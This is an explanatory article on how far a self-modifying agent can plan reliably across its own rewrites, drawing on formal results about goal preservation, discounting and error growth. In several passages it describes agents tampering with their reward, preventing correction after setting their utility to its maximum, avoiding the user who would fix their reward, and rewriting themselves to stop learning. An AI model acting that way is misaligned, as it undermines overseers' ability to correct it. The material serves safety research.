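# How far a self-modifying agent can reliably plan across its own future versions

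## Versions, plans and what counts as reliable

A self-modifying agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing actions, some of which change how it will choose later. It may edit its own program or build another system to take over its work. Either way, the agent that carries out a long plan will differ from the agent that made it. How far ahead such a plan can remain reliable is a question in artificial intelligence that also draws on decision theory and mathematical logic.

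Suppose an agent must transcribe a large archive of handwritten parish registers and publish a searchable catalogue of them. The work will take 120 weeks. Every 20 weeks the agent rewrites itself, mostly to get better at reading old handwriting, so the project will span five rewrites and the sixth version will finish it. Today the agent must decide how much to fix in advance. It could settle the format of the catalogue now so that early and late entries match, though later versions may find the format clumsy. It could put off the water-damaged registers, expecting the fifth version to read them better than the first. It could also leave nearly everything open and plan only as far as week 20.

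### Agents, policies and versions

Most of the formal work starts from a simple model, which *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets out in detail. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is whatever its environment sends back. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. To allow self-modification, Everitt and colleagues split each action into one part that acts on the world and another that names the policy the agent will use at the next step. An agent that always names its current policy does not modify itself.

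A version is the agent as it exists between two changes to its program, policy or goals. Its successor is the next version, whether the agent rewrites itself or builds a new system.

Learning does not by itself produce a new version. A policy already covers every history, including those in which the agent has read ten thousand more pages, so an agent that improves with practice can follow a single policy throughout. Everitt and colleagues make this point about Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps adjusting its estimates of how good each action is. An accident, however, can produce a new version. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its future policy.

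An agent can also change its goal. Everitt and colleagues treat this as almost a special case of changing the policy, because an agent with a new goal will act differently. Conversely, any ordinary policy perfectly serves some goal, such as one that gives the maximum score whenever the agent does what the policy dictates and zero otherwise. Behaviour alone may therefore not show whether a new version has changed its goals or only its methods.

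### Why rewriting and building are the same problem

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments for learning agents, points out that a real agent is a program running on a computer, and that this computer is part of the agent's environment. Textbook theories of rational choice usually place the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game whom nothing in the game can touch.

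Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call an agent in this position embedded. Its future self is one more part of the world that its actions affect. They conclude that building a successor with the same goals and keeping one's own goals steady over time are fundamentally the same problem. The archive agent might overwrite its program at week 20, or start a new program on the machine next door and shut itself down. Either way, some system will be reading registers in week 21, and today's agent can influence what that system will be like.

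Delegation and self-modification also share a logical difficulty. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), an agent that delegates to a second agent must affirm in advance every judgement the second one might make. An agent about to rewrite itself needs the same assurance about its later reasoning, but it cannot prove even its current reasoning sound, because a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true (the Löbian obstacle).

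The equivalence has limits. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that builds another agent faces more directly the problem of giving it the right goal. An agent can rewrite itself without changing its goal, but someone has to specify the goal of a system built from scratch. Versions can also be hard to count. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) remark that it may not be possible to define self-modification if there is no clear boundary between the agent and its surroundings. They avoid this problem, as Everitt and colleagues do, by giving the agent special actions for modifying itself. The archive agent's versions are easy to count because its rewrites are scheduled, but an agent that changed its hardware slightly every day would have no obvious number of versions.

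### How far ahead an agent looks

To compare plans, an agent needs a measure of how good a future is. In the standard model, each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. For the archive, this might be the share of the week's pages that readers can use. The agent does not know what will happen, so it uses a plan's expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by the probability it gives to each.

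Later utility usually counts for less. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay, so the total is

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + γ³u₄ + …

If every step went perfectly, this sum would be 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so an endless run of perfect weeks is worth as much to the first agent as ten perfect weeks without discounting, and as much to the second as a hundred.

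| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 20 weeks away (first rewrite) | Weight of a reward 100 weeks away (fifth rewrite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 weeks | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 weeks | 0.82 | 0.37 |

The choice of γ determines whether the archive agent has any reason today to care about its later versions. Everitt and colleagues note that everything after the first n steps can change the total by at most γⁿ/(1−γ). Everything after the fifth rewrite is therefore worth at most 0.0003 out of a possible 10 to an agent with γ = 0.9, and up to 37 out of a possible 100 to an agent with γ = 0.99. The agent with γ = 0.9 would have little reason to consider who will read the water-damaged registers.

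Tětek and colleagues list several reasons for discounting: limits on what an algorithm can compute, growing uncertainty about the future, and the need to avoid comparing infinite totals. Among discounting rules that treat every starting date alike, only the exponential one keeps preferences consistent over time. Under the others, an agent could abandon its own plan simply because weeks had passed, even if it was never rewritten. But if designers put γ into the agent only to keep its calculations manageable, the 0.00003 in the table is just the weight the agent gives to week 101. A bad catalogue entry still harms a reader in week 101 as much as a reader in week 1.

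The planning horizon is a separate quantity. *Planning Horizon*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines it as how far ahead the agent looks when it decides what to do. A greedy or myopic agent looks one step ahead. A finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, like a doctor who plans one stage for a test and one for treatment. An indefinite-horizon planner works towards an end without knowing how many steps it will take, and an infinite-horizon planner expects to go on forever. The archive agent is an indefinite-horizon planner if it plans until the last register is done. It might well have γ = 0.99 and care a good deal about week 100, but still work out the consequences of its actions only ten weeks ahead because the calculation gets too large beyond that.

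All these horizons count steps rather than versions. A hundred weeks include five rewrites if the agent rewrites itself every 20 weeks, fifty if it does so every two weeks, and only one if it does so once a year. The rate may also change, since an agent that gets better at rewriting itself may do it more often. A claim that an agent can plan a hundred steps ahead therefore doesn't specify how many successors the plan has to pass through. The formal theorems also count steps. In the model that Tětek and colleagues take from Everitt and colleagues, the agent may choose a new policy at every step, so t steps may include anywhere from zero to t policy changes.

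### Where errors come from

An agent that always picked the action with the highest expected value, using correct beliefs, would be perfectly rational. No agent in a complicated world is likely to manage this. Demski and Garrabrant give a structural reason: an embedded agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of that world. Bounded rationality means choosing with limited computation, knowledge or accuracy, and Tětek and colleagues separate four sources of it:

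- Errors of choice. An ε-optimizer is an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best available choice, by its own discounted measure. The archive agent might pick a slightly worse order of work because it did not compare them all.
- Wrong goals. The agent's utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε, as when it gives a little too much credit for pages that are finished but hard to search.
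- Wrong beliefs. The probabilities that the agent assigns to what it will see next are off by up to ε. It may think a register less fragile than it is.
- Too short a view. The agent's discount factor is smaller than the correct one.

An error of choice is a mistake by the agent's own standards, so a more careful agent with the same goals would want to avoid it. But a wrong goal is not a mistake by those standards, so the archive agent that overvalues finished pages has no motive to correct this at week 20 and a strong motive to pass the overvaluation on unchanged to its later versions.

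As Tětek and colleagues say, their model is very simple. They put a strict upper limit on each error and work out the worst case within that limit. A real agent would more plausibly make many small errors and an occasional large one. But the limits show what one could guarantee about an agent if one knew nothing else about it.

### What "reliable" means

A plan is reliable if later versions of the agent carry it out or improve on it, and the result, judged by the planner's original goals, is close to what the planner expected. This definition combines three questions, and people who discuss self-modifying agents can easily answer one and think they have answered another.

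Later versions may not keep the goal. Suppose that at the third rewrite the archive agent's aim slips from a usable catalogue to a high count of transcribed pages. At first nothing looks wrong, because the new version still follows the timetable, which happens to be a good way of getting through pages. The trouble starts when something comes up that the plan doesn't cover, such as a register that takes ten times as long as the others, and the agent decides to skip it.

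Later versions may share the original goal completely and still drop the plan. The fourth version might see that the format chosen at the outset hides half of the family names, and replace it. That would be an improvement by the original goals, and a planner who had locked the format to prevent the change would have done worse. What the agent can sensibly fix in advance depends a good deal on the level of detail. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to driving through an unfamiliar city, where one plans the route beforehand but not each step. The driver relies on a future self to work out the rest, without knowing exactly what that self will do. Reasoning about an agent whose exact choices one cannot predict is called Vingean reflection.

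The agent's forecast of the result may be wrong even if every version keeps the goal and follows the plan exactly. For example, the catalogue may come out badly because damp damaged the registers that the agent had put off, or because the fifth version was no better than the first at reading faded ink.

Here, an earlier version "trusts" a later one if, given the chance, it would not choose to change it. Trust in this sense describes the earlier version's preferences, and the earlier version may be mistaken. For example, the first archive agent could trust the fifth and be wrong about the fifth's eyesight.

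### Where the question came from

The statistician Irving John Good was writing about chains of machines, each designing the next, in the 1950s, before there was any theory of them. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and he thought the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" These two remarks are in tension, because the aim people give the first machine would have to survive a series of designs that they cannot foresee.

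Good did not explain why the aim should survive. Omohundro offered a reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and, more informally, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A change to an agent's own software affects its entire future. If the change makes the agent more efficient, the agent benefits from then on, but if it subtly alters the agent's goals, the agent may behave badly from then on by its present standards. An agent that understands this will examine itself closely before it changes anything. It will also realise that its future versions will want to modify themselves, and that those modifications will serve its present goals only if it has made those goals clear. So it will write its goals down explicitly and guard them. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it had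 wanted.

He allowed three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to its own stored goal, for instance by rewarding time during which the stored goal is zero. An agent in a conflict might adopt a desire for costly revenge and reveal it to deter an opponent. And if storing the goal takes a lot of space, the agent might delete parts it believes it will never need. Omohundro thought this last case improbable, but it is the one that could matter to a bounded agent, because the deletion depends on a forecast that could be wrong. The archive agent, for example, might delete its instructions for Latin entries in week 40 and then find a shelf of Latin registers in week 90.

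Omohundro's argument gives an agent a reason to preserve its goals but leaves open whether it has the skill to do so. The argument bears only indirectly on whether later versions will follow a plan or whether the forecast behind the plan was sound. Formal work, some of it older than his paper, has made the conditions explicit. By 2007 Schmidhuber had described the Gödel machine, an agent that may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved the rewrite beneficial. Orseau and Ring (2011) and Hibbard (2012) later built models in which an agent's actions can alter its future policy. Everitt and colleagues then proved that a perfect planner makes only harmless changes to itself, provided that it foresees their effects and judges them by its current goals. *AI Safety Gridworlds* summarises these results as showing that an agent can avoid harming itself when it makes the modifications directly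 and their consequences for its behaviour are predictable. The archive agent meets the first condition, but the second is harder to meet because the agent rewrites itself at week 20 to get a system that can read what the current one cannot.

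## Why a perfect planner could plan over any number of versions

If the archive agent could foresee exactly how each rewrite would change its behaviour and never made a mistake in choosing, it could pass its plan on through any number of rewrites, as Everitt and colleagues proved. No later version would do worse than the first would have done in its place. This result depends on how the agent values its future, and two ways of valuing it that a designer might easily adopt fail badly.

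Everitt and colleagues also use a variant of the model in which each action names the next policy. In the variant, the agent picks its next utility function, and its next version maximizes that function as well as it can. In both models, the agent can make any change to itself at any time. This exaggerates what a real system could do, but an agent that does no harm with unlimited power over itself should also do no harm with limited power.

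### Three ways to value the future

To compare actions, the agent has to predict who will make its later choices, and it has to settle which utility function will score the results. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ on these points:

- The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- The ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts it as if its present policy would go on making every choice.
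- The realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, and it predicts that whatever policy it installs will make the later choices.

At week 20, the archive agent has γ = 0.9 and a utility equal to the share of the week's pages that readers can use. If it keeps this goal, it expects to score 0.8 every week. It could instead install a goal that gives the top score of 1 every week, whatever happens. A version with that goal would have no reason to work, so we assume that only 0.1 of the pages would be usable. The total for a steady weekly score is that score times the effective horizon of 10.

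| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent would switch to a constant score of 1 whatever its first goal was, because that score adds up to 1/(1−γ), the highest total possible. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that sends its moves as text and finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 permanently. A hedonistic agent types the command, and after that it only has to prevent anyone from reversing the change. At worst, it becomes an agent that cares only about its own survival. A realistic agent doesn't type the command, because its later self would then win fewer games.

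The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification because it gives the same value to any two actions that differ only in the policy they install. It may therefore install a policy that damages its own circuits. Designers can build such an agent by accident if they assume that actions never affect the agent itself. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a test for this mistake. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a gold coin, but the grid also contains a flask of whisky. Drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, which makes most of its later moves random. An agent that ignores this effect expects to walk straight to the gold after drinking, so it has no reason to avoid the whisky.

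*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) suggests that, among ordinary learning algorithms, Q-learning may naturally overlook changes to the agent's later behaviour, while some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may allow for them.

Hedonistic and ignorant agents can both be optimal by their own measure and arbitrarily bad by the original goal. Rationality alone may not require an agent to be realistic instead. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the general claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to pursue it. If this is right, we can't expect goal preservation from rationality alone. The theorem makes a narrower claim, about agents that score both options by the goal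 they have when they choose. By that score, switching loses by 8 to 1.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem starts from a first version whose policy is optimal by the realistic measure. It also requires modification-independence, which means that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs depend on which self-modifications it has made. Then at every later step, whatever the agent has perceived,

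Q₁(h, πₜ) = Q₁(h, π₁)

Here h is the history so far, π₁ is the first policy and πₜ is the policy in charge at step t. Q₁ is the expected value of the action a policy picks, calculated with the first version's beliefs and utility function. In words, the first version values the later version's action exactly as much as the action it would have picked itself.

The proof uses induction, showing that the claim holds at the first step and that if it holds at one step, it holds at the next.

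1. At step 1 the first version is in charge, and by assumption it picks the best action.
2. Suppose that the version in charge at step t also picks the best action by the first version's standard. That action includes a choice of policy for step t+1.
3. Imagine that the chosen policy would do worse than the first policy after some percept, such as the arrival of a Latin register. After any other percept it can at most equal the first policy, which is already optimal.
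4. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so the chosen policy is strictly worse on average.
5. The agent could therefore have done better at step t by acting the same way in the world and installing the first policy. This contradicts step 2, so the next version must also pick the best action, and the argument repeats.

Omohundro's exception for an agent short of storage space cannot apply here, because the agent in this model can use storage without penalty. It would gain nothing by deleting part of its goal, and it might need that part later.

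Tětek and colleagues found a shorter proof. If a later version lost an amount δ at step t, the first version would have counted this as a loss of γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1. A perfect planner loses nothing at step 1, so δ must be zero. They add that the equality holds only with probability one, not with certainty as Everitt and colleagues state. Both papers assume that there are finitely many percepts and that each always has nonzero probability, so this makes no difference over any finite number of steps.

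Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that his agent would not modify itself, but he assumed that it would do so only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and still find only harmless changes. The ignorant agent's problems come entirely from ties, and Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result holds for that agent too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the 2016 paper as showing that self-modification is harmless exactly when the agent judges the future by its current utility function. This omits a second condition, that the agent must foresee how the change will affect its choices. The ignorant agent meets only the first condition.

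The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. A later version might choose very badly in situations that its predecessors would never have brought about. This does not matter for a perfect planner, but a single mistake could put an imperfect agent in one of those situations.

### No limit in versions

The proof holds for any number of versions. It compares each version with the first, not just with the one before it, so there is no small loss at each handover that could add up.

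Discounting sets no limit either, as long as it is exponential. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to a reward 100 weeks away, but if its calculations are exact and use no resources, it will still prefer that reward to nothing. A perfect planner would take care over who reads the water-damaged registers, even if it hardly valued the result. According to Tětek and colleagues, the theorem holds for any time horizon and any degree of discounting.

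But the theorem guarantees only that later versions will do as well as the first. The first policy already gives the best action for every history, so no successor can do better. A perfect planner might rewrite itself to run faster while behaving in the same way, but it would never need a fifth version to read what the first could not. The archive agent rewrites itself because its first version is not good enough, so the theorem applies less well to it than to a perfect planner, which has the least need of successors.

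An agent can preserve a wrong goal through as many versions as a right one. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues illustrates this with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the settings itself by standing on certain squares. An agent that simply maximises the reward it receives changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects everything. The realistic agent avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores future changes to its goal neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and it gathers diamonds as the designers intended.

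The same blindness that makes an agent drink the whisky leaves it open to correction here. According to the 2019 paper, the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the goal from accidents or to let the user change it. The 2016 paper mentions a related problem. If an agent's utility function is meant to change as it learns what people want, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that does not learn. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes solving this by converting a goal into one that accepts updates sent through designated channels. It proves, under stated conditions, that no other goal with this property performs better on the original goal, and it claims that the conversion also removes the motive for deliberate self-modification.

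The theorem also does not prevent every kind of cheating. A realistic chess agent might alter the chessboard program to report wins, even though it will not set its utility to 1. Altering the program changes what the agent perceives but not its goal.

### When the premises fail

Step 5 of the proof needs an agent that never accepts even a slightly worse action. Suppose the archive agent, with γ = 0.9, may make errors worth up to 0.1 out of a possible 10, and the next crate has a 1 in 100 chance of containing Latin registers. A successor that permanently stopped work on opening such a crate would lose at most 9. The expected loss is therefore at most 0.09, so the agent could install this successor and stay within its margin. This example adapts one from Tětek and colleagues, who show that such losses can grow as the agent keeps modifying itself.

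The theorem's equality does not require the first version's beliefs about the environment to be true, because it measures value by those beliefs. But if they are false, every version may faithfully follow a plan that turns out badly. A self-modifying agent's most troublesome false beliefs are about what a change to itself will do. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the whisky grid with agents built on language models. Its description of the grid calls the whisky an "item" worth 5 points and does not mention that picking it up makes the agent's actions random. A realistic planner that relied only on this description would pick up the item, just as an ignorant one might.

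Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the agent knew how its actions would modify it. The next step they propose for the theory is for the agent to learn this. Exploration, which means trying actions that look inferior in order to learn from them, usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring and lose its means of finding out that it is wrong. Even so, wrong beliefs do not by themselves limit how many versions the agent can plan over. Tětek and colleagues found that, if the agent still chooses perfectly, the worst loss from wrong beliefs is no greater with self-modification than without it.

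Everitt and colleagues called modification-independence mainly a technical assumption in 2016. The 2019 paper divides it into three conditions. The agent's goal must not directly affect the world, it must carry no information about how the world will change, and it must not refer to itself. Omohundro's agent that gains by storing a goal of zero violates the third condition. The second condition fails if the agent could learn something useful from the user's reaction to a change, because the agent then has a reason to make the change just to see the reaction.

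The first condition fails whenever others can see what the agent wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an agent whose utility function is partly visible might change it in order to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. Suppose a second archive can inspect the agent's program and lends its registers only to agents that care about returning them on time. The agent best serves its present goal by coming to care about this too. When the loan is due, the first version would have kept the registers for a few more weeks, but the new version returns them, so the equality in the theorem fails at that point. The plan as a whole still serves the first version's goals better than refusing to change would have, so a plan can be reliable even where the theorem does not apply.

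Other bargains preserve less of the original goal. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a very poor system that accepts payment to adopt a marketer's aims. Similarly, a defeated military system may accept new goals that keep some of its old ones, because the alternative is destruction. Miller and colleagues suggest that agents in highly competitive environments might all end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents. The last version's goal might then depend more on its competitors than on the first version.

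The 2016 model also leaves out anything else that might change the agent's program. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, earlier studied environments that can read and rewrite that program, so the agent can die. In such an environment, step 5 of the proof fails because the agent can install the first policy at step t but cannot be sure it will still be running at step t+1.

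## How small mistakes of choice can grow over many self-modifications

Tětek and colleagues proved that small mistakes of choice can grow into large losses when an agent can modify itself. Even if an agent that never chooses wrongly can pass its plan through any number of versions without loss, an agent whose choices fall short of the best by at most 0.01 can eventually lose far more than 0.01. By its own measure, it may lose almost nothing at the start, but after enough steps it may have been replaced by a version that achieves nothing.

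### The bound and its proof

The theorem concerns an agent of this kind, an ε-optimizer. Tětek and colleagues assume its accuracy only at the start, before it has seen anything. At a later step t, they compare two ways of continuing from the same situation. In one, the version now in charge carries on. In the other, the first policy takes over again. The loss at step t is the difference in expected value, counted from step t onwards. Given modification-independence, as in the theorem for perfect planners, the average loss is at most

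min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1−γ))

The proof is the short one for perfect planners with a margin added. An average loss of δ at step t is discounted to γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1. The agent's choice at step 1 was within ε of the best, so γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε, and δ is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The second term is the effective horizon, the most that any agent can gain or lose.

For the archive agent with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a loss of 1 in week 45 is a tenth of everything it could still achieve from then on. Discounted to week 1, that loss is slightly less than 0.01, so the agent may accept it.

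| Step | Largest average loss, γ = 0.9 (maximum 10) | Largest average loss, γ = 0.99 (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.08 | 0.012 |
| 41 | 0.68 | 0.015 |
| 61 | 5.6 | 0.018 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.019 |
| 120 | 10 | 0.033 |
| 917 | 10 | 99.6 |

The bound reaches total loss after about 67 steps with γ = 0.9 and after about 917 with γ = 0.99. This comparison slightly favors the more patient agent, because the allowed error of 0.01 is a smaller share of its maximum value of 100 than of the other agent's maximum of 10. If both agents could err by a thousandth of their maximum, the bound for the patient agent would reach total loss at about step 688.

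Greater accuracy helps little. With γ = 0.9, the bound doubles about every 6.6 steps, so making ε ten times smaller delays possible total loss by only 22 steps. To keep the possible loss below 1 in week 120, when the catalogue should be finished, the archive agent would need an ε of about 0.0000036. With γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.01 is enough to keep the possible loss below 0.04 out of 100 for the whole project.

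### A countdown to failure

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does this badly, since an upper bound alone does not show that one exists. Each week the agent can take a good action, which earns a utility of 1, or a bad action, which earns nothing. It has a numbered series of policies, each of which installs the next. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the first 66 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad action. Valued from week 1, the utility lost from week 67 onwards is 0.0096, so the first policy is within its margin of 0.01. Valued from week 67, the loss is the full 10.

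In this example, the loss at every step is at least γ times the bound, so the bound is tight up to a factor of γ. With γ = 0.9, no one could lower it by more than a tenth without assuming more about the agent.

An archive agent that followed the example would transcribe perfectly for 66 weeks and then stop for good. The loss grows from 0.08 in week 21 to 5.3 in week 61, while the agent is still working perfectly, because the loss includes the future and the stop is getting closer. Its rate of growth depends only on γ. The rate would also depend on how error-prone the versions were if each version's mistakes led the next to make larger ones, which is what the word "deterioration" wrongly suggests here. In the slides for a 2021 talk, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit" and name alternatives to it as the important question.

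Whether the loss matters therefore depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really value week 67 at a thousandth of week 1, they lose almost nothing. But Tětek and colleagues regard self-modification as a serious problem if the designers added the discount factor γ only to keep the calculations manageable.

One alternative proposed for study is a fixed period with no discounting. The archive agent would count each of its 120 weeks equally, so in week 1 it would count a loss in week 100 in full. The same short proof would then limit the loss to ε at every step. However, the agent would have to compare plans for the whole 120 weeks to within 0.01, which may be the calculation its designers wanted to avoid.

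### Unlikely events

The bound limits the average loss, not the loss in every possible history. Tětek and colleagues show why with an example in which the agent's first percept is α with probability ε(1−γ), which is 1 in 1,000 for the archive agent, and β otherwise. The agent then chooses between action *a*, which earns full utility forever, and action *b*, which earns nothing forever.

Suppose that the agent installs a successor that takes *b* after α and *a* after β. In advance, this costs it 0.009 on average, which is within its margin. But if α does arrive, the successor loses all 10 at step 2, when the bound on the average loss is still only 0.011. (The printed example has the successor take *b* after the common percept instead. That would cost the agent nearly everything, so it would not be an ε-optimizer, and the example works only with the two percepts swapped.)

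An agent may therefore accept a very large loss if it is distant or improbable. Giving more weight to the future helps only with distant losses. The archive agent's successor stopped work because of a crate of Latin registers. That loss was improbable, so the agent could have accepted it even without discounting the future.

### What the worst case requires

The 67 and 917 steps are opportunities for the agent to modify itself, not numbers of versions. The countdown example uses a new policy every week, but a single rewrite can do the same damage. Suppose the first archive agent's choices are still within 0.01 of the best available in week 20. It would reject a successor that would stop in week 67, because the loss from that stop, measured from week 20, is 0.07. But it could accept one that would stop in week 86, which is as far from week 20 as week 67 is from week 1.

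If the successor's choices are also within 0.01 of the best available, then by week 40 it will value the coming stop at a loss of 0.08, which is more than it tolerates, and will install something better. The stop happens only if the successor has lost this accuracy. A plan can fail after a single careless rewrite or survive any number of careful ones, so the theorem doesn't give a number of versions over which plans are reliable.

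The countdown doesn't require self-modification, since a single fixed policy could also work for 66 weeks and then stop. Tětek and colleagues find a difference between agents that can modify themselves and agents that can't because they assume that the latter stay within ε of the best choice at every step. This is reasonable if ε describes a decision procedure that the agent runs afresh each week. In week 60, an agent using that procedure would count the coming stop as a loss of nearly 5 and avoid it, but an agent that can modify itself may have replaced the procedure by then. The theorem is therefore more worrying for rewrites that change how the agent decides than for rewrites that only help it read faded ink.

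Real agents have less control over themselves than the model allows, but Tětek and colleagues note that, over a long period, limited control may amount to nearly unlimited control. They say that not every such agent will do as badly as the bound allows. A real agent would have no tendency to make its errors where they do the most harm. They suspect that more realistic models of error would show similar growth in the long run, but they have not proved this.

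Finally, nobody in the model corrects the agent. In the countdown example, an operator who reinstalled the first policy every 20 weeks would prevent the failure, because policy number 67 would never run. Reinstalling the first policy loses at most ε wherever that policy is still within ε of the best. But the archive agent would lose a good deal by going back, because it expects its later versions to be much better readers than its first.

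### Why errors of knowledge do not grow

Wrong goals, wrong beliefs and short-sightedness are errors in what the agent knows. In each case, Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent chooses perfectly, so it always takes the best action by its own mistaken standard. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent's later versions do as well as the first by that standard. The agent therefore keeps its mistake without making it worse, and the same limit on the loss applies in week 100 as in week 1.

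When an agent has wrong goals or wrong beliefs, the proofs first bound how far it can misjudge the value of any plan. The plan it picks can be worse than the best plan by at most twice that bound, because it may undervalue the best plan by the full bound and overvalue the one it picks by just as much.

| Error of 0.01 in | Largest loss, correct γ = 0.9 (maximum 10) | Largest loss, correct γ = 0.99 (maximum 100) |
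|---|---|---|
| Utility function | 0.2 | 2 |
| Beliefs | 1.65 | 99.5 |
| Discount factor (0.01 too small) | 0.69 | 41.7 |

With a wrong utility function, an agent's loss can reach the limit of 2ε/(1−γ). Suppose one way of indexing the registers is worth 1 a week and another is worth 0.98, but the archive agent scores both at 0.99. It has no reason to prefer the better one and may use the worse one forever, losing 0.02 a week and 0.2 in total. Random errors are less harmful. Tětek and colleagues also consider the case where each score is randomly too high or too low, and in a similar example the expected loss is at least 0.05.

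These losses are small because the utility function is never wrong by more than 0.01 in any situation, which is a demanding condition. An archive agent that scored ordinary pages correctly but gave full marks to blank transcriptions of Latin pages would have an error of 1 on those pages, and the formula would give no useful limit on the loss.

An agent with wrong beliefs can lose at most 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) in utility. Tětek and colleagues show how bad this can be with an example in which one bad percept ends all further utility. The archive agent, for instance, might have to choose between a safe heater for the storeroom and one with a 2% chance each week of starting a fire that destroys everything. The agent thinks that both have a 1% chance, so it may pick the dangerous one. With γ = 0.9, it loses about 1.5 out of 10 units of utility. With γ = 0.99, it loses about 66 out of 100, because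 the risk of fire builds up over the longer future that it values.

**Wrong discount factor.** Tětek and colleagues consider agents that are too impatient, since long-term planning is hard and designers are more likely to err in that direction. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives half of all its weight to roughly the first 6.6 steps. It is therefore almost indifferent between about six and a half perfect weeks followed by nothing, and about six and a half useless weeks followed by perfect ones forever. If the correct factor is 0.99, choosing the first of these can cost about 87 out of 100. A good approximation to the largest loss, when γ is close to 1, is

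(2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1−γ*)

where γ* is the correct discount factor and k = −1/log₂γ is the number of steps after which a reward's weight halves. (The paper's version lacks the minus sign in the exponent and would give a loss greater than the maximum.)

An error that does not grow can still cause large losses from the first day. An impatient perfect chooser can lose more in week 1 than the ε-optimizer with γ = 0.99 can lose in several hundred weeks.

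When an agent has all four faults, the limits add up, and only the one for errors of choice grows with time. Tětek and colleagues note that changing the agent's discount factor, γ, can sometimes improve the combined guarantee. As the two tables show, a larger γ slows the growth of errors of choice but makes the agent more vulnerable to wrong beliefs, so there is no simple rule for choosing it.

### Would it help an agent to know its own error?

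Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew the size of its own error, ε, would be more reluctant to modify itself. The agent in their model does not explicitly know ε. Knowing it seems useful, but the agent would have to reason about it with the same imperfect procedure, so its conclusions might be off by just as much. The researchers suggest looking for models in which an agent can reason about its own limits more accurately than it can predict the world.

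The answer probably depends on what causes the error. If the archive agent's calculations are imprecise, it may be unable to tell a plan worth 8.00 from one worth 7.99. Knowing this, it could keep its current program unless it expected a rewrite to gain clearly more than 0.01. This rule would stop the countdown at the first step, because installing the second policy brings no gain.

But the rule would not protect the agent from a useful rewrite with a fault that takes effect much later. Suppose that in week 20 a rewrite would raise the share of usable pages by a tenth, but also contains a fault that will stop all work in week 90. With γ = 0.9, the improvement adds nearly 1 to the rewrite's value and the fault subtracts less than 0.01. The agent would install the rewrite unless it looked for a version without the fault, and it would have little reason to look. It might even predict the stop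 correctly, in which case knowing its own ε would not help, because the problem would be the low weight it gives to week 90.

### Other ways for improvements to add up to a loss

No one appears to have directly extended or disputed the theorem. But later papers describe other ways a series of apparent improvements can make an agent worse, and some of these ways don't involve discounting.

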